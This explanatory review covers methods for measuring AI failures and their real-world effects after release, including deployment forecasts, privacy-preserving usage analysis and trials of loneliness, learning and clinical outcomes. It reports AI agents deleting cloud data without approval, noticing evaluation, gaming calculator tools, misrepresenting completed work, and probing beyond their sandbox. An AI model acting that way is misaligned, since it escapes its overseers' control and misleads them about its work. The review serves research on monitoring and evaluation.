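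Later results were less reassuring about whether agents notice that they are being evaluated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behavior, such as deleting cloud data without approval, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra showed awareness of being evaluated in its written reasoning in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra's advantage remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed such awareness, but the models may also have been aware without writing it down. OpenAI also cautions that its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

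### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the method with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when using recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behavior 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is accurate enough for a rough estimate but not for certifying a small improvement.

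Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. WildChat prompts reproduced GPT-5.1's high rate of calculator hacking, even though people wrote them years before that model existed. For the six behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviors. That is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold for all misaligned behavior, unless they calculated the two averages differently.

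The weakness is unsurprising because WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, about two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning. Hiding this reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse.

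Public conversations let outsiders compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged the replies. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (correlation 0.97). However, the judge may have favored OpenAI's models. The two methods may also agree only because both mostly detect ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, although Petri is meant to find more dangerous behavior.

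### What one reply leaves out

Deployment Simulation grades one reply at a time. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but these only predicted failures per turn, so they could not show whether a user gradually became more dependent on the model. For emotional reliance, the simulation missed a large rise even in the per-turn rate.

The forecasts also leave the rate per conversation uncertain. If every conversation had ten turns, GPT-5.4's rate of 39 hateful replies per 100,000 turns could mean that between 0.039% and 0.39% of conversations contain at least one.

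Discarding the later turns also removes evidence, since the user may complain, correct the model or report that its advice failed. No user has responded to a new reply, so it lacks this evidence. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) uses people's responses in real conversations to find failures nobody had anticipated, but this works only after release.

The sample leaves out much of OpenAI's business. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, software that other companies build on OpenAI's models, Codex, employees' conversations, Temporary Chats and anything with an attached file. It also excludes people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. People may be more likely to use Temporary Chats or withhold their data when they discuss something sensitive, so the sample could underrepresent personal crises.

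A successful forecast also does not prove that the graders are right. If they wrongly flag 20 of every 100,000 harmless replies both before and after release, the forecast will look accurate even when every flag is false. Researchers need to correct for grader error here, as in any other survey of conversations.

The audit for new misbehavior also has limits. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but this is only one behavior, and a fairly common one, and the researchers ran the audit in retrospect. When they audited GPT-5.4's real conversations, they found nothing new. With about 700,000 samples, they could rule out new kinds of misaligned behavior that occur more than about once in 35,000 turns, assuming the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times. Rarer failures require the methods for forecasting tails.

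Finally, all these rates describe behavior, not outcomes.

### Studying use without reading the conversations

After release, a developer can study the new model's real conversations directly, but those conversations contain private information that users never agreed to show researchers. Anthropic uses a tool called Insights, formerly Clio, to find patterns without anyone reading the conversations. A researcher writes a question, such as what kind of guidance the user wants. Claude answers it for every conversation in the sample, and the tool groups the answers into categories. The researcher sees only the categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

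In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups design their own studies with the tool, each on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Social and Language Technologies Lab at Stanford University found that in over half of the conversations, people handed Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. In nearly three quarters, people set the direction while Claude assisted. Findings like these could help estimate the harm per failure in the additive model, because a mistake in a legal document usually does more damage than one in a poem.

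The Human Information Processing Lab at the University of Oxford studied how people feel while using Claude. Its early results link Claude's refusals and disagreement to users pushing back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, is studying how much time coding agents save.

The outside groups may publish results that are inconvenient for Anthropic. The company can review their work only for accuracy, user privacy, its own confidential information, and material that would help people break its rules. It is publishing the aggregate data, so anyone can reanalyze the percentages. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data.

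But nobody can read the underlying conversations, so outsiders cannot check whether Claude put them in the right categories. A badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to notice. Anthropic's staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this because every new dataset needed another privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations. Some questions that worked well there still gave misleading results on Claude's traffic, which contains less casual and creative use.

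METR had a better way to check part of its analysis. It compared Claude's estimates of how long tasks take with known times from an earlier study of developers, and found a correlation. The correlation supports using the estimates to rank tasks by length, but not necessarily to measure time saved. If every estimate were double the true time, the correlation would be perfect, but the estimated speedup would be twice the real one.

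Developers could allow a similar check for other questions by adding conversations, either invented or donated by volunteers, whose correct labels the outsiders already know. The outsiders could then estimate the tool's error rates without seeing anyone's private messages.

Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which categories it had changed or removed and why, and these made up less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. Changing or removing so few hardly affects a study of ordinary work, but they could contain most of the cases in a study of failures that affect one conversation in 10,000.

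### Privacy and following one user over time

Williams and colleagues could not tell whether failures were spread over many users or concentrated in a few, because OpenAI removed account identifiers before the analysis. Anthropic's study of disempowerment and the percentages of conversations from Insights have the same limitation.

Distinguishing the two cases requires a label that links each user's conversations, and linked conversations reveal more about that user. A question about a rare disease may not identify anyone by itself, but combined with a year of questions about a job, a small town and a divorce, it could identify the user even without a name.

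A developer could reduce this risk by linking conversations inside its own systems and releasing only counts. Suppose a million users have 20,000 flagged conversations in a year. If the flags fall on users at random, the counts differ greatly from those in a case where 400 people have 50 each:

| Flagged conversations in the year | Users, if spread at random | Users, if concentrated |
|---|---|---|
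| None | 980,199 | 999,600 |
| One | 19,604 | 0 |
| Two or more | 197 | 400 |

The developer would have to sample users and keep all their conversations, instead of sampling individual conversations as Deployment Simulation does. A random 1% sample of conversations would include two or more of a user's 50 flagged conversations only about 9% of the time.

Even counts can expose people once an analyst divides them by country, age and subject. A table might show that three teenagers in a small country had repeated conversations about suicide. Hiding or merging such small groups protects the people in them, but it also hides where harm may be most concentrated. Counts also can't show how a person's conversations changed over the year. A program inside the company would have to analyze each user's history in order to measure such changes, and release only a summary, such as the share of users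 whose messages became more hopeless. Outsiders would find this program's judgments even harder to check than labels for single conversations.

A user can also spread a harmful aim across requests that look harmless separately, which is a reason to analyze accounts as well as conversations. OpenAI already has automated systems that scan for unsafe patterns across conversations. Companies can therefore link conversations when they have a strong enough reason, but deciding how much linking to allow for research on users who have done nothing wrong is harder.

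## Measuring what happens to people, and a plan for a deployment

A developer's records end when the user closes the chat, so they can't show whether a student later passed an exam or a patient saw a doctor. Fan reviewed research on AI and skills and found that the usage datasets contained no learning outcomes, even though one had over four million conversations. The experiments that measured learning had at most about a thousand participants.

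Two websites with built-in tests or ratings had both. After ChatGPT came out, students on one of them, a learning platform with 3.2 million recorded interactions, spent less time on problems that AI could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. Anyone who saw only the unsupervised scores would have thought the students were learning more.

### Linking conversations to outcomes

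Fan proposes to close the gap by connecting students' conversations to tests they take without AI:

1. Test what each student can do at the start.
2. With the student's consent, label each exchange by topic and by who did the planning, writing and checking.
3. Test the same topics without AI, both immediately and after a delay, and include new kinds of problem.
4. Where possible, randomly assign how the assistant helps, for instance with answers, hints or feedback.

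Matching the tests to the topics is important. Fan reanalyzed a public dataset of 181 university students who scored much higher on assignments with AI than on exams without it. But the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap could not be attributed to AI.

A study like this has to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about $16/d^2$ people in each group. An effect of 0.4, which is typical of the trials, requires 100 people per group, but an effect of 0.1 requires 1,600. If the students come in classes of 25 and the intraclass correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, which raises the requirement from 1,600 to about 5,400 per group. Fan advises planning for effects of 0.1 to 0.2 and recruiting thousands of students.

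Linked records could also be used for surveillance. Fan would let students opt out without academic penalty, keep the students' data away from teachers who grade them, delete it after a set time, and never use it for decisions about individuals. These protections are worth having, though the students who rely on AI most may be the least willing to take part.

OpenAI is building something similar with the University of Tartu and Stanford. *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes software that tracks how each learner's conversations change over time and combines this with standardized tests and, where available, exam scores. The partners are studying it with nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18. In an earlier trial with over 300 college students, those with access to ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than those using ordinary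 online resources, but the two groups showed no clear difference in neuroscience.

### Personal and ambient exposure

Linked records still cover only people who use the assistant. Parikh and colleagues take their distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research, where ambient exposure is the pollution in a city's air and personal exposure is what one resident breathes in. A person can change how they use a chatbot, which is personal exposure, but only an institution or a regulator can change how an insurer's AI handles claims, which is ambient exposure. Studies that follow a group of individuals over time suit personal exposure, while comparisons between places or periods suit ambient exposure.

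Parikh and colleagues compare using platform data to studying the effects of smoking with data only from cigarette buyers. The people missing from platform data also differ from users. In the US survey they analyze, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. No nationally representative survey yet links AI use to health outcomes.

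In their example of a better study, researchers would follow adolescents aged 13 to 17 who have never been diagnosed with depression. They would measure chatbot use over 12 months through questionnaires and app logs. The outcome would be a new depressive episode, defined as a clinical diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire. The analysis would adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, friendships and social media use.

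Suppose 8% of light users and 10% of heavy users become depressed in a year (invented figures). Detecting that difference would take about 3,200 adolescents in each group. Even then, the heavy users might have turned to chatbots because they were already becoming depressed but had not yet been diagnosed. Repeated measurements would help establish which came first. Researchers should also measure social media use before the chatbot use they are studying. Chatbot use may reduce social media use, which would make a later measurement of it a mediator instead of a confounder.

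### Which study answers which question

| Design | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Individual trial | What happens to a person who gains or loses the assistant while others carry on as before? | Misses effects on other people |
| Cohort | How do people with different habits fare over months or years? | The people differ in other ways |
| Staggered release | What changes in the places that get the assistant first? | Those places may have been changing anyway |
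| Randomizing whole groups | What happens when a whole school or clinic adopts it? | Needs many groups |
| Two-stage randomization | How much of the effect reaches people who don't use it? | Needs many groups with different levels of use |
| Natural experiment | What happens when an outage, a ban or a withdrawal removes it? | Often brief and easy to evade |

A trial that randomizes individuals can detect harm from conversations that contain nothing wrong. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites. Most participants used AI mainly to get things done, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected were about relationships or personal reflection.

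Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but the groups did not differ significantly in working time, mood or broader well-being. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking AI. A grader would rightly pass a chatbot's answer to a recipe request, but that answer can still replace a call to a relative.

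The result is encouraging for this kind of study but not very precise. The published p-value implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.19. Participants knew which group they were in. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Everyone had agreed in advance to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people most dependent on it.

Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They also said they were using AI less, but the usage records some of them shared showed no significant difference. The lower loneliness may be a lasting effect of the trial, or it may reflect continued lower use of AI.

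Cohort studies can follow people for longer, but they lack random assignment. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it more intensely at the start tended to keep doing so, and sustained use went with lower well-being and less time with other people. These links were weak, and the follow-up survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time, so unhappy people may instead have withdrawn from their friends and turned to chatbots. The follow-up also missed 63% of the original participants, who may have included those who fared best or worst.

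### Releases, groups and bans

A developer who releases a feature in some countries before others creates a comparison almost for free. If $\bar Y$ is the average outcome, the estimated effect is

$$(\bar Y_{\text{early, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{early, before}}) - (\bar Y_{\text{late, after}} - \bar Y_{\text{late, before}})$$

This method is called difference-in-differences. Subtracting the change in the late countries removes trends common to both groups, assuming outcomes in both would otherwise have changed in parallel.

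Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this method on Change.org, a petition website that released its AI writing tool in the United States, Britain and Canada 11 weeks before Australia. Access to the tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions more alike. Independent raters judged petitions written with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive on average, so an evaluation of the text alone would have counted the tool as a success. But the share of petitions that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −6.4 to +1.3.

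Australia is the only late country in the main analysis, so anything unusual there, such as the national referendum it held during those weeks, could distort the result. Analyses that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results, which makes this less of a worry.

Sometimes researchers have to randomize whole groups because people in the same group influence one another. *AI-Integrated Learning Management System for Middle School* (2026), a plan for a school study, would randomize classrooms or schools so that students with AI can't share its help with students in the control group. If schools refused to go without the system, the study would use a stepped-wedge design, in which all the schools get the AI in successive waves, ideally in an order decided by lottery.

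Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized clinicians instead of patients in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, because a clinician can't forget the AI's advice when the next patient comes in. The trial included 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients in 16 Kenyan clinics. Experts rated the notes of clinicians with AI more highly, and the odds of the experts finding the treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high as in the control group. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group, compared with 2.0% in the control group.

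After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw odds were higher with AI, and the two results probably differ in part because the mix of clinics differed between the groups. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and 9% in the control group. The AI greatly improved paperwork and may have helped patients a little, but it did not clearly improve their health.

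Randomizing whole schools gives the overall effect of adoption but leaves no non-users in the schools that adopt. In two-stage randomization, researchers randomly assign each school a level of coverage, such as none or half of its students, then randomly choose which students get the assistant. They can then estimate both the direct effect on users and the indirect effect on non-users.

Bans, outages and model withdrawals can also provide comparisons. When Italy banned ChatGPT in 2023, output fell sharply but only briefly, according to *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), because Italians found ways around the block. Such a short disruption can reveal little about effects that take months to build up or fade. Outages are even shorter, but they could show whether people can still do their work when the assistant suddenly disappears. If a developer permanently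 withdraws a model, researchers can follow its users for longer and compare them with users of other models. However, those users chose the model, and losing it may upset them in a way that never having had it would not.

### AI agents as a cohort

Researchers can use the same methods to study the AI systems themselves. Jiang and Colditz (2026), in *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?*, propose following AI agents much as the Nurses' Health Study followed more than 100,000 American nurses to learn how smoking and other habits affected their health. An agent's underlying model corresponds to a nurse's genes, and the number of tasks it has completed corresponds to her age. Researchers give every agent the same tasks but don't tell it how to behave, then record which behaviors come before a bad outcome.

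In Jiang and Colditz's first cohort, 200 agents, built on nine models, each worked through 18 data-analysis tasks in a test environment. The exposure, which they call curiosity, was opening a file in the task folder that the task did not require. The outcome was probing, defined as going outside the folder or trying something the environment blocked. Agents probed in 18% of tasks. The odds of probing were about twice as high if the agent had already opened an unnecessary file in the same task (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). If this relationship is causal, preventing agents from opening unnecessary files would prevent about a quarter of the probing.

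Agents opened unnecessary files less often as they completed more tasks, from 32% of their first six tasks to 19% of their last twelve. Probing stayed at about the same rate, so a developer could not expect it to disappear with experience. Only 72 of the 200 agents ever probed, but those 72 did so in about half of their tasks on average.

A second cohort of 106 agents gave wrong or missing answers in 30% of tasks. Agents that had inspected the data more often in earlier tasks made somewhat fewer errors in the next one. When two agents built on the same model did the same task, one was right and the other wrong 19% of the time, so a single run per model would miss that variation.

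Cohort studies became important in medicine partly because researchers can't assign people to smoke. Developers can run experiments on agents under almost any condition, so they don't have to rely on correlations. For example, a developer could remove the unnecessary files from a random half of the task folders and see whether probing fell. This experiment gives the agent no instructions, so it avoids Jiang and Colditz's objection that an agent told to be curious shows only obedience. The cohort is more useful for finding behaviors worth testing, and for monitoring deployed agents whose work a developer doesn't want to disturb. The agents in the cohort worked alone on artificial tasks, so the rates of each behavior may be quite different in real use.

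### A plan for an assistant with 50 million weekly users

The following plan combines the methods covered so far and is not any developer's actual program. The assistant, sample sizes and thresholds are invented. Each row tests one assumption of the additive model.

| Assumption | Quantity | Unit | Design | Comparison | Threshold and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure rates are precise enough | Unsafe answers to people at risk of suicide | Conversation | Clinicians read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations of this kind each month | A fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 | Five or more failures: read a second sample, and restore the previous version if it also has five |
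| Tests match the traffic | Failures by task and type of user | Turn | Forecast the rates, then release the new version to a random 1% of users | Actual rates against the forecasts, and against the old version in the same weeks | More than three times the forecast in any group: stop the release and find out why |
| A user's conversations don't affect one another | Loneliness on a validated questionnaire | User | Pay half of 10,000 volunteers to stop for eight weeks, then survey everyone again eight weeks later | Volunteers who stop against those who continue | 95% interval entirely above 0.05 standard deviations of added loneliness: redesign and repeat |
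| People don't affect one another | Exam scores without AI | School | Two-stage randomization in 200 schools | Students without the assistant in schools with half coverage and in schools with none | Scores lower by 0.1 standard deviations or more: stop expanding in schools |
| Grades correspond to harm | Delays in getting needed medical care | User | Survey consenting users 30 days after a health conversation | People who got a failed answer against people who got a passed one, for similar questions | Delays less than twice as common after failed answers: rewrite the grading criteria |

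The thresholds only work if the developer publishes them before collecting the data. Otherwise the developer can too easily decide that a disappointing result is acceptable.

For the crisis conversations, the alarm is set at five failures in a monthly sample of 10,000, the smallest number that puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate above one in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 5,000, about 5% of samples would still reach five failures. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be nearly half, so the plan calls for a second sample before any change. If the true rate were one in 1,000, about 97% of samples would raise the alarm. At ten minutes per conversation, reading the sample would take about ten full-time clinicians, which a company of this size can afford. They would read only conversations from people who have agreed to it, so the estimate could miss the most private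 users. Catastrophic answers are too rare for this method to measure, so experts still need to test for them by attacking the model before release.

The forecasts could come from Deployment Simulation, which is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a limit of twice the forecast would trigger for about one group in eight even when nothing unusual had happened, and a limit of three times the forecast for about one in 30. The fixed limit for crisis conversations still applies, so a dangerous rate would trigger it even if the forecast was too high.

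The loneliness trial should use questionnaires because, as Mitchell and colleagues warn, people's messages give only weak approximations of their mental states. If 8,000 volunteers finish, the standard error is about 0.022, and an estimated effect of about 0.094 or more triggers the threshold. An effect as large as the one Zhao and colleagues found would trigger it about 60% of the time, or more often if the analysis adjusts for loneliness at the start. Paying people $40 a week to stop would cost at most $1.6 million.

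If loneliness follows a bell curve, a limit of 0.05 standard deviations would still allow a shift that puts about 140,000 more of 50 million users over two standard deviations above the old average. The trial will again miss people who refuse to stop for the payment offered, so the developer should also follow a cohort of consenting heavy users without asking them to change anything.

The school study has less power. With 100 schools at each level of coverage, 100 students per school and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.05. The estimated loss would cross the threshold only half the time if the true loss were 0.1, but almost always if it were 0.2. Adjusting for earlier exam results would help more than adding students to the same schools. The comparison also works only if students without the assistant don't switch to a competitor's.

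Linking the grades of answers to what happens to users is hardest, because people who receive bad answers may have asked harder questions or already been sicker. Comparing similar questions removes only part of this problem. When the developer introduces a new safeguard, it can also randomize the order in which users receive it and check whether harm falls along with the number of failed answers.

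### Objections to measuring outcomes

Outcome studies take longer than benchmarks, which a developer can run overnight, but they need not take years. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes four-week trials of an AI tutor in English secondary schools. Teachers ran the trials, and a website handled the randomization and analysis. A developer could keep a similar system running and enroll new volunteers every month. Some outcomes, such as depression over a year, can't be measured sooner, but a developer can study them while the product is on the market, as drug companies do.

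Tests with simulated users cost less than studies of real people and can be run between them. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) graded 48,540 simulated six-turn conversations with ten models for behavior that might help or harm users. The models showed the desired behavior in 68.7% of the tests for it and avoided harmful behavior in only 53.1% of the tests for harm. These scores describe how models behave toward simulated users, and the researchers say that evaluators must ultimately relate such behavior to real outcomes.

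Models also change during a study. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, by which time much better models were available. This is a serious problem for measuring the effect of one particular model, but less serious for measuring the effect of access to a service that keeps changing, which is what users experience. Corpus and colleagues likewise studied access to Change.org's tool instead of trying to identify who had used it. To separate the effects of different versions, a developer can record which version produced each answer and keep a small random group of users on the old one. Results from trials that vary a behavior, such as giving hints instead of answers, should also stay relevant longer than results from trials of a particular model, though this isn't certain.

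Developers can fairly object that they can't answer for every social effect of AI. If a town becomes lonelier because its residents use assistants from five companies, none of the five can measure the whole effect from its own records, so it makes sense to divide the work. A developer can measure failures and outcomes among its own users, which covers most of the plan. Governments and independent researchers are better placed to study schools and towns, and to add questions about AI to national health surveys. They still need the developer's help, because only the developer can randomize who gets a release first or link conversations to survey responses.

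### What European rules require after release

The European Union's AI Act sets binding obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models. A code of practice, published in final form on July 10, 2025, gives them a voluntary way to comply. Its safety rules, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most advanced ones. The experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these obligations.

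Companies that sign the safety chapter commit to assessing risks for as long as the model is in use. They run lighter evaluations at points chosen in advance, monitor the model after release, take serious incidents into account, and investigate more thoroughly when the results warrant it. They also keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, since the evidence might otherwise be lost by the time they learn of an incident.

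CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies must define measurable levels of risk in advance, so they can't relax their standards just before a release. But companies set their own limits on acceptable risk, and the levels depend on a model's capabilities, not on what has happened to its users. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that the code sets deadlines for reporting incidents such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, though the law firm Latham & Watkins finds the code's criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

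These duties fit sudden disasters better than gradual harm. A small rise in loneliness produces no single incident to report. It may not count as a systemic risk either. The drafters take that term to cover risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and an older model might make people just as lonely. Parikh and colleagues want rules closer to those for medicines, with mandatory data sharing, independent audits and registries of people's exposure to AI.
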